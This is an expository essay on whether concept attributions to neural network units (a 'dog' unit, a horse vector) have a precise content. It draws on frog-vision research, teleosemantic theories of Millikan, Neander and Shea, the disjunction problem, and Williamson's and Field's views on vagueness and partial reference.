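# Attributing concepts to neural networks when their precise content is indeterminate

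## What it means to say that a network has a concept

A concept attribution is a claim that a system has, or uses, a concept of something. Researchers often make such claims about artificial neural networks, which are programs built from many simple numerical units whose connections change during training. They report that one unit of an image classifier detects dogs, or that a chess program has the concept of king safety. Most of these attributions are coarse, in that they leave open which of several more exact contents the researcher means. "Dog" may stand for dogs, for dog heads, or for anything with fur and a snout. Philosophers ran into the same difficulty with animals, and have argued most about the frog.

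### The frog and the dog unit

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while using magnets to move small objects across the inside of an aluminium hemisphere in front of its eye. They already knew that a frog will starve among motionless food but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat.

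Lettvin and colleagues named one group of fibres net convexity detectors. Such a fibre fires when a small dark object enters its patch of the visual field, and it keeps firing if the object stops there. It does not respond to the straight edge of a large dark shape. When the experimenters waved a colour photograph of flowers and grass in front of the eye, the fibre did not fire. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object over the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved the two together. They were tempted to call the fibres "bug perceivers".

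Whether that name is right depends on what the frog's state represents. Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, sets out the case as philosophers usually discuss it, with a single inner state between the sight of the prey and the snap of the tongue. (Real frogs use several visual cues and vary the strike with distance and angle.) The state could plausibly represent a fly, food, or merely a small, dark, moving thing. In the frog's usual surroundings the three tend to go together, because the small, dark things that move there are often flies, and flies are food. But when the frog snaps at a passing air-gun pellet, it makes a mistake if the state represents flies or food, and no mistake if it represents small, dark, moving things. Snapping at a small, dark, edible beetle as it moved past would be a mistake only if the state represents flies.

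Nobody in this debate holds that the frog's state represents pellets, even though pellets may well trigger it reliably. The list of candidates is therefore short, but it still has more than one entry. Artiga (2020), in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, gives a similar list for the target-selective neurons that some insects use in hunting, which might represent prey, a flying insect, a small target or a black dot.

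Suppose a unit in an image classifier fires strongly at photographs of dogs. A researcher looks through the pictures that activate it most, sees a dog in each, and labels the unit "dog". But the same pictures also contain fur, snouts, floppy ears and a lot of grass. Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, asks whether such a model represents dogs or just "fluffy looking things". The question matters in practice because a network may learn to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background, a finding cited in Freiesleben (2023), *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*.

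Labelling neurons automatically still leaves their content indeterminate. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) describes network dissection, which compares the part of an image that a neuron responds to with regions that a separate program has labelled from a fixed list of concepts. Its developers used it to find an "airplane" detector in a network whose task was to recognise scenes such as airfields and hangars. But the method cannot find a concept that is missing from the list, and any region of an image fits many descriptions. Räz writes that the network may be detecting "a shiny tube with horizontal bars" where people see a plane.

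### Content and vehicle

Philosophers distinguish a representation's content from its vehicle. The content is what is represented, or the condition the world must meet for the representation to be correct. The vehicle is the internal state or part that carries this content, such as a neuron in a brain or a unit in a network. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the difference with a person who sees a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street and takes it for a cat. The vehicle is some state of the person's brain, and the content is *cat*. The newspaper is the target, the thing the person is trying to represent, and because it is not a cat, the person misrepresents it.

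A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not hold. Many philosophers hold that a state can represent something only if it can also misrepresent. The choice among candidate contents is therefore more than a choice of words, because each candidate counts different responses as mistakes. When the dog unit fires at a sheepskin rug, that is an error if its content is *dog* but not if its content is *fluffy thing*.

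In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, the word "feature" is often used both for the part of a network that represents something (the vehicle) and for what it represents (the content). Williams collected examples from two influential papers. Olah and colleagues wrote in 2020 that neural networks "consist of meaningful, understandable features", which makes features parts of a network, but the same paper describes neurons "dedicated to recognizing dog related features", which places the features in the picture. Elhage and colleagues, in 2022, mostly used the word for properties of the input, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but they also called a curve detector a feature. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) recommends separate words for vehicle and content, because what a model represents and which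 part of it does the representing are different research questions.

Using the word "feature" only for vehicles would not end the disagreement. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four internal things that researchers call features: a neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a component of a circuit (a subnetwork that accounts for some behaviour). *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a feature as a geometric structure inside the model whose activity predicts the presence of a concept and is causally relevant to it. This definition identifies the vehicle by its content, so no one can tell which structure is the feature until the researcher has specified the concept.

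A coarse attribution can therefore leave open what in the world the network represents, which part of the network represents it, or both. With the frog, the electrode sat on a known fibre, but the content was still in dispute. Freiesleben gives an example of the reverse, in which a teacher credits a child with the concept of addition because she gets moderately difficult sums right that she has never met before, though the teacher knows nothing about her brain. Similarly, researchers have found a direction in language models that steers them towards or away from refusing a request, but Barez and colleagues point out that other structures elsewhere in the model may also carry the concept of refusal.

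Freiesleben offers two conditions for a part of a model to represent a learned concept. The part must become active when the model processes instances of the concept, and removing or altering the part must remove or alter the concept's role in the model's predictions. He adds that learning a concept comes in degrees, as with a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones. Both conditions test the part against a concept chosen in advance, so a part that passes for *dog* may also pass for *fluffy thing* if no picture in the test set shows one without the other.

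### How researchers look inside

An activation is the number a unit outputs for a given input. A layer of *d* units produces *d* numbers, which can be treated as a point in a *d*-dimensional space. Single units often respond to several unrelated things (cats and cars, in one case), so researchers also study directions in this space. A direction is a fixed pattern of numbers across many units. To measure how strongly an input activates a direction, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the pattern and add up the products. Many concepts seem to have such a direction. It is a hypothesis that all concepts do, and there is a good deal of evidence against its strong form.

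A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. For example, they show the network many pictures, record the activations of one layer, and train the probe, often a simple logistic regression, to predict from those activations alone whether a picture contains a dog. If the probe succeeds on new pictures, the layer holds information that correlates with the presence of dogs, though the network may not use that information.

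In an intervention, researchers change a network's activations to see how its output changes. They might set a unit to zero, paste in the activations from a different input, or add some multiple of a direction, and then let the rest of the network run. If adding the "dog" direction makes a classifier detect dogs in pictures of empty rooms, then the direction affects what the network does, which a probe alone could not establish.

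Probes require the researcher to name a property in advance. A sparse autoencoder does not. It is a model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. If *h* is the list of activations for one input, the autoencoder approximates it as

*h* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ

where the *d*'s are the learned directions, usually several times as many as the layer has units, and almost all of the *z*'s are zero for any one input. In the standard version, training minimises the squared error of this approximation plus a penalty on the total size of the *z*'s, and the penalty keeps the number of active directions low. The result is a list of directions without names. A researcher, or another language model, then looks at the inputs on which a given direction is most active and writes a label.

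That last step is a concept attribution, usually a coarse one. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) warns that being able to label a learned feature does not show that the feature matches a human concept, or that the label describes what the feature does in the computation. The list also changes with the experimenter's settings, so the next run may not reproduce a labeled direction.

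### Vagueness, indeterminacy and ignorance

One way a label can fail to settle a question is by being vague. A word is vague when it has no sharp boundary between the cases it applies to and those it does not. "Bald" clearly applies to some heads and clearly does not apply to a full head of hair, but no particular number of hairs marks the change.

A term or state has indeterminate reference when no fact settles which of several things it refers to. Bergman imagines a sentence, S, which is indeterminate between "there is a fly over there" and "there is a small dark moving thing over there". Each meaning could be perfectly precise, but no fact settles which one S has. S would be a poor tool for communication, but Bergman thinks it would not be useless, because a talking frog that heard it could still decide what to do.

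Both of these differ from ignorance. Most people don't know how many hairs they have, but there is a number, and someone could find it by counting. Even after the count, it may still be unsettled whether the person is bald. Similarly, someone who knew everything about how speakers use S would still find nothing that picks out one meaning.

Timothy Williamson, a well-known opponent of this distinction, argues that vague words have exact boundaries that speakers cannot know, so vagueness is a kind of ignorance. Bergman calls the theory meticulously argued and notes that it has not won wide acceptance. Someone could similarly hold that the dog unit in a network has an exact content that nobody will ever be able to identify.

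The dog unit may well involve both vagueness and indeterminacy. Even if its content is *dog*, a cross between a dog and a wolf is a borderline case, which is ordinary vagueness. The doubt about whether its content is *dog* or *fluffy thing* is a matter of indeterminacy. Räz also classes his example of the plane and the shiny tube as indeterminacy, a version of the indeterminacy of reference that the philosopher W. V. Quine argued for in human language.

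### Four readings of a coarse attribution

A researcher who says "this unit detects dogs", and declines to be more exact, could be making any of four claims.

A researcher who calls a unit a "dog" unit may think that it has one exact content and that she does not yet know which. "Dog" is then a placeholder that more work should allow her to replace. Artiga's definition of the indeterminacy problem starts from the same assumption, since it says that a theory of content has the problem if it warrants several contents where science and common sense warrant only one. Most philosophers who write about what a frog represents when it sees a fly have also assumed this, and have proposed theories that select one content based on what the frog can detect or what its ancestors needed. The assumption fits experimental practice, since experimenters keep testing whether a "dog" unit really responds to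 dogs. But it also requires some fact about the unit that determines which content it has.

Or she may think that no candidate is the only right one. Bergman argues that the frog's state has several contents at once, and that a full description has to mention them all. A coarse label would then be no worse than an exact one. An exact label might even mislead, if it suggested that the rival candidates were false.

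She may also be making no claim about inner content. On this reading, a system has no content beyond its pattern of behaviour, and saying that a classifier has the concept of a dog is a useful summary of how the whole system sorts pictures. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Dennett, according to which no determinate fact fixes meanings apart from someone's interpretation. Bergman's position is easily confused with this one, and he distinguishes them by comparing his view with Donald Davidson's. Davidson held that different interpretations can capture the same state of mind equally well. As Bergman understands him, each of these interpretations is complete, whereas Bergman himself holds that an interpretation naming only one of the frog's contents leaves something out.

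Finally, the unit's content may not match any human word. Barez and colleagues allow for this by defining a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can appear in different contexts, whether or not people have a natural description for it. Freiesleben counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate about it, and he concludes that networks probably learn both human and non-human concepts. His evidence for non-human concepts includes texture patterns in images that help a network predict the right class but that people do not use. He also reports a more sceptical proposal by Florian Boge, that networks develop "functional concept proxies" rather than concepts. A proxy plays a concept's inferential role in certain contexts without capturing its meaning or its relations to other concepts. Whether the unit carries a non-human concept or a proxy, "dog"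 would be the closest available translation, but a rough one.

The four claims part company over the sheepskin rug.

| What the researcher means by "dog unit" | What it amounts to when the unit fires at the rug | What further research could supply |
|---|---|---|
| One exact content, not yet known | Either a mistake or a correct response, and nobody yet knows which | Evidence for one candidate |
| No candidate is the only right one | A mistake with respect to *dog*, correct with respect to *fluffy thing*, and no further verdict | A complete list of the candidates |
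| No content beyond behaviour | It depends on what the whole classifier goes on to do with the picture | A better account of how it treats such pictures |
| A content our words do not fit | Correct or mistaken by a standard that both English phrases misdescribe | A new term, or a description of the responses that uses no familiar concept |

Some of these readings can be true together. A content without an English name might be exact, or it might be one of several equally good candidates that all lack names. Different readings may also hold for different systems, or for different states of one system. Bergman thinks that the frog's state is indeterminate and that human beliefs are not, because a belief can rest on many kinds of evidence and feed into many kinds of action, while the frog's state links one narrow sort of stimulus to one sort of response. By that standard, an edge detector in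 the first layer of an image network is more like the frog's state than like a human belief. The representations in the middle layers of a large language model are much harder to classify.

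## The view that the state has one precise content

A researcher who uses "dog" as a placeholder for a unit's content assumes that the unit already has an exact content and that more work would reveal it. Many philosophers think she has to assume this. They argue that a unit with no exact content cannot misrepresent anything, and that a state that cannot misrepresent does not represent anything either.

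### Error and explanation

When the dog unit activates in response to a sheepskin rug, whether it has made an error depends on what it represents. If no fact settles what the unit represents, then nothing makes its response an error, and we lose the reason for calling it a representation at all.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) adds a reason from scientific practice. Scientists explain why behaviour succeeds or fails by whether the representations behind it are correct. If a robot arm misses a cup, saying that its controller misrepresented the cup's position explains the miss only if the controller represented some particular position. Scientists also argue as though there are facts about precise content. They dispute whether the brain's mirror neuron system represents other agents' goals or just patterns of movement, and whether infants represent what other people believe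 or only track what those people do. Often both sides agree about what the cells respond to and how the subject behaves, so they must disagree about something else.

A theory has to give the state a single content, and that content has to be plausible. A theory could easily reach a single content by combining all the candidates, so that a hunting dragonfly would represent a small, black, nutritious, non-poisonous mosquito. Artiga rejects this in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* because no scientist attributes such contents. He borrows the philosopher Karen Neander's joke that a theory on which every mental state means "today is Tuesday" would also avoid indeterminacy.

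The argument from error shows that some cases must count as mistakes, but not that every case must be either clearly a mistake or clearly not one. If a frog's state were unsettled between *fly* and *small, dark, moving thing*, it would still be wrong about a large pale hand. Philosophers who accept several contents rely on this point, so a defender of one content has to be able to say which one it is.

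### The disjunction problem

The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the problem with Joan, who sees a small fox and takes it for a cat. If foxes can cause her state, then on this proposal its content is *cat or small fox*, and Joan has made no mistake. Any apparent error can be removed in the same way, by including its cause in the content. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, a name that goes back to Jerry Fodor, because each added cause joins the content with an "or".

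In *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue between an alignment researcher and a philosopher, Wentworth and Petersen (2025) apply the problem to neural networks. They imagine a network that removes noise from pictures and contains an activation vector for horses. When it is given a noisy picture of a cow at night, the horse vector fires and the network turns the picture into one of a horse. An observer would call this a mistake. But a researcher looking for the horse vector usually looks for one that fires when, and only when, a horse is involved. Because this vector fails that test, she might conclude that it is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. In the imagined case she would be wrong, because the vector has a single content and sometimes fires in error.

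Collecting more pictures would not help her. Suppose the vector fires on 1,000 pictures, of which 950 show horses and 50 show cows at night. The label "horse" fits 95% of the firings, and "horse or cow at night" fits all of them. Shea gives the general rule. For any state *R* and any two conditions *C*₁ and *C*₂,

P(*C*₁ or *C*₂ | *R*) ≥ P(*C*₁ | *R*)

Given that the state has occurred, the probability that at least one of two conditions holds is never lower than the probability that a particular one of them holds. A researcher who picks the most probable condition will therefore never have grounds for choosing "horse" over a disjunction that includes it. At the limit, she would choose "anything that makes the vector fire", and the vector could then never misrepresent anything.

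One remedy is to count only what triggers the state in good conditions. Perhaps only horses activate the vector in daylight. But we then need a reason to count daylight, and not night, as good conditions. The obvious reason is that horses are easier to recognise by day, which assumes that the vector is supposed to recognise horses.

The researcher could also bring her own standard. Petersen points out that people do this when they say that an image classifier has mistaken a raccoon for a cat, because they already want it to pick out cats. Philosophers, however, have looked for a state that is wrong by its own standard, whatever anyone wants from it. A reader's comment under the dialogue suggests looking at the predictions that follow. If the system predicts that a flashlight will show a horse, and the flashlight shows a cow, the system was wrong. If it gives equal odds to brown fur and to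 black and white patches, then *horse or cow at night* may be an accurate description of its state. This approach works well for systems that make predictions and can check them. But it assumes that we already know the content of the prediction, and the disjunction problem applies to predictions too.

### Content from function

Wentworth and Petersen describe a way to give the state one precise content based on its function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. This is teleosemantics, the family of theories on which a state's content depends on what evolution or learning selected it for.

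1. Natural selection preserves a trait because of some of its effects. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product.
2. A thing keeps its function even when it fails to perform it. A heart that has stopped is still for pumping blood. This supplies a standard that comes from history and does not depend on an observer.
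3. Some parts of an animal have the function of producing a certain state when a certain condition holds.
4. That condition is the content of the state. If the state occurs when the condition does not hold, it misrepresents.

On this account, the network's vector represents horses if training shaped it to fire at horses, even if the training was imperfect and cows at night also set it off. A researcher would have to find out what the vector was optimised for as well as what it does now. Wentworth is not convinced that this is the right account of function, but he values it because it at least addresses misrepresentation, which correlations in a trained network cannot explain.

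Functions, however, can be as hard to specify as contents. Fred Dretske, one of the first philosophers to base content on function, discussed ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets align with magnetic north and steer the bacteria down towards sediment that has little oxygen, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria swim up and die. Their magnets may have misrepresented where the oxygen-free water is, or their function may be only to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, which they did correctly. Evolution favoured the magnets for doing both, since the bacteria found the sediment by following the field.

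### Neander and Millikan on the frog

The same choice arises for the frog, and the two best-known answers are Neander's and Ruth Millikan's. Both philosophers derive content from natural selection, but they disagree about what the frog represents.

Millikan derives the state's content from how the frog uses it. The visual system produces the state, and a second mechanism uses it to aim and shoot the tongue. That mechanism's function is to feed the frog. In the past, it fed frogs, and so helped them survive, only when the state corresponded to the presence of something edible. Millikan therefore takes the content to be *frog food here now*. Darkness and movement are not part of the content because they do not nourish a frog.

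Neander begins with what triggers the state. Natural selection can favour a sensitivity only if some ancestor had it, and no frog's visual system has ever responded to nutritional value as such. Frogs' eyes did respond to things that were small, dark and moving, and selection favoured this because such things were often food. So the content is *something small, dark and moving*. The light that reaches the frog's retina also triggers the state, so Neander adds a second condition to exclude it. The system responds to the light as a means of responding to the object, and not the other way round, so the state represents the object.

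A frog that snaps at an air-gun pellet has made a mistake on Millikan's theory but not on Neander's. Frogs can still make mistakes on Neander's theory, as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a region deep in the brain, snaps at the experimenter's hand or at its own limbs.

Critics say that Millikan's theory makes contents too specific. A diseased fly does not help a frog, and neither does a healthy fly with a crow beside it, so the content of the frog's visual state might have to be *uninfected food with no crow nearby*. Millikan answers that the visual system could have the function of signalling this only if something that reaches the eye carried information about infections and crows, and that nothing does.

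Paul Pietroski's objection is harder to dismiss. He imagines the kimu, colour-blind creatures in which a mutation produces a brain state that responds to red. They enjoy the state, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to look at something red, which keeps them away from the snorf that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spread only because it helped the kimu avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory the state therefore means something like *fewer snorf this way*, even though a kimu might not recognise a snorf it was looking at. Pietroski adds that if there were a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would hurry to join them. Millikan accepts the result. She replies that a state need not represent what causes it, since otherwise a tortoise could never see something as food, because nutritional value is invisible.

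Neander can claim support from vision researchers, who generally hold that the brain represents an object's surface features before anything deeper. Shea thinks she has answered a different question. On his view, scientists who study how a toad detects its prey are asking how it picks out the thing it represents, and that question makes sense only if what the toad detects can differ from what it represents. He also imagines a toad that moves to a place full of small, black, moving things that are not flies. The toad does badly there, but if its state means only *small, dark and moving*, the state is correct every time and does not help explain the failure.

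The theories suit different explanatory interests, since Neander's content helps explain how the frog finds its target and Millikan's helps explain why snapping at it benefits the frog. Artiga tries to improve on them by first using Millikan's method to list the properties that explain why the behaviour succeeded. He then takes the content to be the property that best explains why the others occur together. On this account the frog represents flies, because being a fly explains why a thing is small, dark and nutritious, whereas being nutritious does not explain why it is dark.

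Shea gives a counterexample to proposals of this kind. A rainforest frog spawns in small pools, nearly all of which are inside pitcher plants, and it finds them by the plants' look and smell. The plant explains why the look, the smell and the pool occur together. But the eggs need only water, and a frog that spawned in some other pool would not be making a mistake. Artiga could reply that his method considers only properties that explain the behaviour's success, which may exclude the plant. This reply depends on Millikan's method having already produced a suitable list of properties.

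### Task functions, and how much precision to expect

Shea's theory ties content to what he calls task functions. An outcome is a task function of a system if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce the outcome robustly, meaning in response to different inputs and in varied circumstances. Second, either the outcome must have helped to stabilise the system's behaviour in the past, or someone must have designed the system to produce it. Stabilisation can come from natural selection, from learning with feedback, or from the outcome keeping the individual organism alive.

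He illustrates this with a simple machine on wheels that moves along a line and stops at a place *T*, where it recharges its battery. One internal register, *r*, varies with the machine's distance from the start of the line, and another, *t*, holds a fixed value that corresponds to *T*. The machine computes the difference

δ = *t* − *r*

and sets the speed of its wheels accordingly, so that it stops when δ reaches zero. It reaches *T* from many starting points, and reaching *T* in the past is part of the reason why it is still running. So reaching *T* is a task function. The register *r* represents the machine's position, because the correlation between the two directly explains how the machine gets to *T*. If noise disturbs *r* and the machine stops short, then *r* has misrepresented its position.

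For the frog, the task function is catching prey. That rules out *little black thing*, because a thing does not keep a frog alive by being little and black. It also rules out the pattern of light on the retina, which helps explain the catch only because it is a sign of a fly. Shea finds no reason to choose between the two remaining candidates, *fly* and *flying nutritious object*. Whether *fly* covers only one order of insects or other flying invertebrates too is also unsettled. He says only that the frog represents something "flyish".

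Shea does not regard this as a defect in the theory. Like Bergman, he expects little precision from such a simple mechanism. Its state may have both contents, or it may have a single content that our language has no exact words for, though he doubts the latter is true of the frog. He expects more precision when a state has more uses. For example, people and many animals have a system for roughly comparing the number of things in two groups. Its states also correlate with total area, but only number explains why the comparisons succeed across many kinds of objects and rewards, so the states represent number.

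When states work together, the possible contents of each also limit those of the others. Shea discusses a circuit in the prefrontal cortex that judges coloured, moving dots. One state could represent either that most of the dots are red or that the display is mostly red. Another could represent that the reward depends either on the majority of dots or on the overall density of colour. The circuit's choices make sense only if both states concern dots or both concern density, which rules out two of the four combinations. Ten states with two possible contents each would allow 1,024 combinations if they were independent, but only two if all of them had to match. This is encouraging for a defender of precise content, because a state inside a large network may interact with thousands of others. But these interactions don't guarantee that only one possible content will remain.

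### Functions in trained networks

For artificial networks, training can take the place of natural selection. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract that argues against this approach, the philosophers who take it include Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. On their view, if training selected an internal state because it carried information about something outside the model, the state has the function of representing that thing. Suppose an image classifier's training set contained many horses and a few cows at night, all correctly labelled. The vector's firing at the horses reduced the classifier's error and its firing at the cows increased it, so the vector's function is to indicate horses.

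But suppose the training set had contained no cows at night. Firing at horses and firing at horses-or-cows-at-night would then have reduced the error by the same amount. Fodor raised this objection about frogs in surroundings where flies are the only small, dark, moving things. Shea answers that selection is a causal process, and that two properties that always occur together can still differ in what they cause. This answer works for a frog, which digests the fly, but it is less clear that it works for a classifier, which receives horses only as pixels with a label attached.

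Theories that make content depend on history also have a problem with copies. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and producing, by chance, an exact physical duplicate of himself. On most versions of teleosemantics, the duplicate has no thoughts because it has no past. Similarly, a file of random numbers might happen to match the weights of a trained horse classifier. The two networks would sort every picture the same way, but on these theories only the trained one would represent horses. Shea accepts this for simple systems. He compares a machine formed by accident that catches passing objects with another that reliably deflects them off the edge of its hand. Nothing about their present behaviour makes a catch the right result for one or a miss the right result for the other. Once the machines begin to learn from feedback, they acquire task functions and can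 fail.

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes that a network's functions come from what people intend to do with it. A system's deployment function is whatever people design, deploy or use it to do. A component's function is whatever it does to help the system do this, even if those people know nothing about the component. For example, ancient Roman concrete resisted seawater because of plate-like mineral structures that its makers could not have imagined, but on this account the minerals still had the function of forming those structures. The abstract's main argument is that interpretability researchers want to predict and repair failures in the tasks people now use a model for, and what happened in training may have little to do with those tasks.

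The training and deployment accounts can give different contents to the same state. Suppose a language model has learned to predict the next word of ordinary web text, and one direction in it becomes active whenever a sentence repeats something people commonly write. This direction improved the model's predictions during training because familiar claims tend to continue in familiar ways, so its content on the training account is *people commonly say this*. A company then uses the model, with its weights unchanged, to answer factual questions. Much of what people commonly write is true, so the direction helps the model give true answers, and its content on the deployment account is *this is true*. When a customer asks whether people use only ten per cent of their brains, the direction becomes active for the claim that they do. This activation is correct on the training account, since people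 often make that claim, but on the deployment account it misrepresents a myth as a fact.

Each account gives one content, so a defender of precise content must choose between them or explain how functions combine. The deployment account fits the way engineers talk about failures. But a second company might use the same model to write realistic dialogue, in which characters should repeat popular myths, and the direction would then have a different content on each company's servers. A defender of the deployment account can accept this and say that a state has one content in each use. But then nobody could find out the content by studying the network alone, and the standard for whether the state is wrong would come from the users rather than the state itself. Shea counts design as a source of task functions but leaves it out of his account of where content first comes from, since the designers'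 intentions already have content.

Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, turn this dependence on the outside world into a general principle. They imagine a woman, Lucie, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because a neural network has given her a score of 550. She asks why that number is an assessment of her credit. The bank shows her the network's weights, but they do not answer her question. On their account, the score is about her credit because the designers trained the network to match the scores that human assessors had given in millions of earlier cases. With other training data, the same starting network might have learned to predict people's politics. Cappelen and Dever compare looking for content in the computation to studying the threads of a dollar bill to find out why it is valuable.

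They allow that a system's internal state may help determine its content. This matters for the dog unit because facts about training and society apply most naturally to a network's final output. Lucie also points to one neuron in the middle of the network and asks what its number means, and the bank's use of the score is not an answer to that question. Someone could answer by saying what the neuron contributes to the score, as the deployment account suggests, but they would have to examine the computation to find out. The environment may therefore determine what counts as success, but each part's contribution still depends on the computation inside the network.

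### Natural properties

Cappelen and Dever also discuss a stop sign detector that has learned from two piles of photographs, one with stop signs and one without. It must respond to some property that most photographs in the first pile have and most in the second lack, but that property, which they call *S*, may be a complicated relation among pixels that no human could grasp. Small changes to a picture, such as a few bits of coloured tape on the sign, can make the detector fail to detect the sign. The detector has made an error if it represents stop signs, but has responded correctly if it represents *S*.

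In the 1980s the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to choose between contents like these. In his view, some properties are natural, meaning that they mark real divisions in the world, and others are artificial. A standard artificial example is "grue", which applies to things that are green if someone examines them before a certain date and blue otherwise. He thought that when two properties fit the use of a word equally well, the word refers to the more natural one. By this rule, a vector would represent horses rather than horses-or-cows-at-night. Shea reaches a similar conclusion without ranking properties by naturalness, because he derives content from causal explanations, and arbitrary disjunctions rarely explain anything.

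Wentworth has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Most of the detail in any part of the world makes no difference to things far away, and the detail that does can be summarised briefly. He expects a wide range of learners, human or artificial, to find roughly the same summaries, because those are the ones useful for prediction. This is an empirical claim about which states learners form, whereas Lewis's proposal concerns what a word or state refers to once it exists. A defender of precise content could combine the two to argue that networks tend to form a state for horses and that *horse* is the best candidate for its content.

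The main objection to Lewis is that naturalness rules out contents nobody took seriously but doesn't decide between the serious candidates. *Fly* and *flying nutritious object* are both respectable categories, one in biology and the other in ecology. So, arguably, are *dog* and *furry animal*. A defender can reasonably reply that naturalness was never meant to determine content alone, and that function can be used to choose among the remaining properties. But this brings back the disagreement between Neander and Millikan.

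A critic of Wentworth can point out that image networks benefit from texture patterns that people do not use, and that pictures with bits of tape can fool a network but no human. These cases suggest that learners sometimes settle on different abstractions. A defender can reply that training on a narrow set of photographs does little to teach a network what a horse is, and that broader experience should bring it closer to the human category. Even if it does, two learners may agree about nearly every horse but not about the exact boundary of the category.

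### Boundaries that nobody can know

Timothy Williamson's theory of vagueness would supply the exact boundary. A head with no hairs is bald, and it seems that adding one hair never turns a bald head into one that is not bald. Repeating this step would make even a head with 100,000 hairs bald. Williamson rejects the step and holds that, for some number *n*, a head with *n* hairs is bald and a head with *n* + 1 hairs is not. This lets him keep ordinary logic, in which every statement is either true or false.

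He also explains why nobody knows the number. To know something, a person must be right by more than luck, so they must also be right in cases too similar to tell apart. So a person can know that a head with *n* hairs is bald only if a head with *n* + 1 hairs is bald too. If *n* is the largest number of hairs a bald head can have, this condition fails, and nobody can know that a head with *n* hairs is bald.

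Suppose a researcher turns a picture of a horse into a picture of a donkey in 1,000 small steps, and the horse vector's activity gradually falls. On a view like Williamson's, if the vector's content is *horse*, there is one step at which its firing changes from correct to incorrect. The question of whether its content is *horse* or *horse or cow at night* could likewise have an answer that nobody can find out.

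Most critics of Williamson ask what could put the boundary for "bald" at one number of hairs rather than the next, since nothing in the way people use the word seems to single one out. The question is more pressing for a network, because researchers can in principle record every weight, training picture and use, and still see nothing that picks out step 412. Williamson replies that meaning depends on use in a way too complicated for anyone to work out, and that our lack of a method for deriving the boundary does not show that there isn't one. Researchers with a complete record of the network would still lack that method.

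The reply makes the view hard to refute but gives a researcher little reason to adopt it. She could not distinguish a state whose exact content nobody can discover from a state that has several contents. She could keep treating "horse" as a placeholder, but no further work would let her replace it.

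## The view that no single content is the right one

On Williamson's theory, a state has an exact content that the researcher can never find. Other philosophers think she can't find it because it does not exist. On their view, if several candidates fit everything there is to know about a state, none of them is the only right one. These philosophers still have to explain which statements about the state are true, and the best-known answers come from work on scientific terms and vague words.

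### Partial reference

Newton's physics has one quantity called mass, and Einstein's has two that could inherit the name. Rest mass, *m*₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, *m*, grows with the body's speed *v* relative to the observer:

*m* = *m*₀ / √(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the sun, the two differ by about five parts in a billion. At 87% of the speed of light, relativistic mass is about twice rest mass.

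Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact determines whether Newton's word "mass" referred to relativistic mass or rest mass. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he proposed that it partially refers to both. A Newtonian statement about mass is then true if it holds for both quantities and false if it fails for both. If it holds for only one, no fact determines whether it is true.

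"A body has the same mass for every observer" is true if "mass" means rest mass and false if it means relativistic mass. The reverse is true of "Momentum is mass times velocity." So neither statement is determinately true or false. But Newton's physics contains both, and they are not both true under either meaning. Newton's physics is therefore definitely wrong somewhere, even though no fact settles which of the two statements contains the mistake.

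Field gives an older example in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000). Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, because on the surface of the Earth an object with more mass almost always weighs more. A 60-kilogram rock on the Moon has three times the mass of a 20-kilogram rock on Earth but only about half the weight. Field holds that there is no fact about whether the Moon rock is "heavier" in the pre-Newtonian sense. A rock with both more mass and more weight than another is definitely heavier. He denies that the old word referred to nothing, because then nobody before Newton ever said anything true by calling one thing heavier than another.

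A dog unit is in a similar position if almost all the fluffy things in its training pictures were dogs and almost all the dogs were fluffy. Whether the unit represents dogs or fluffy things, firing at a poodle is correct and firing at a helicopter is a mistake. No fact settles whether firing at a sheepskin rug is a mistake.

A loose definition is not enough for partial reference, which requires at least two serious candidates. Papineau (1996) argues in *Theory-Dependent Terms* that theoretical terms have imprecise definitions, but that this does not normally make their reference indeterminate. For example, physicists might disagree about which facts belong to the definition of "electron". If only one kind of particle comes close to fitting any of the definitions, the word still refers to that kind of particle. Similarly, a coarse label for a unit does not make the unit's content indeterminate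 if there is only one serious candidate for that content.

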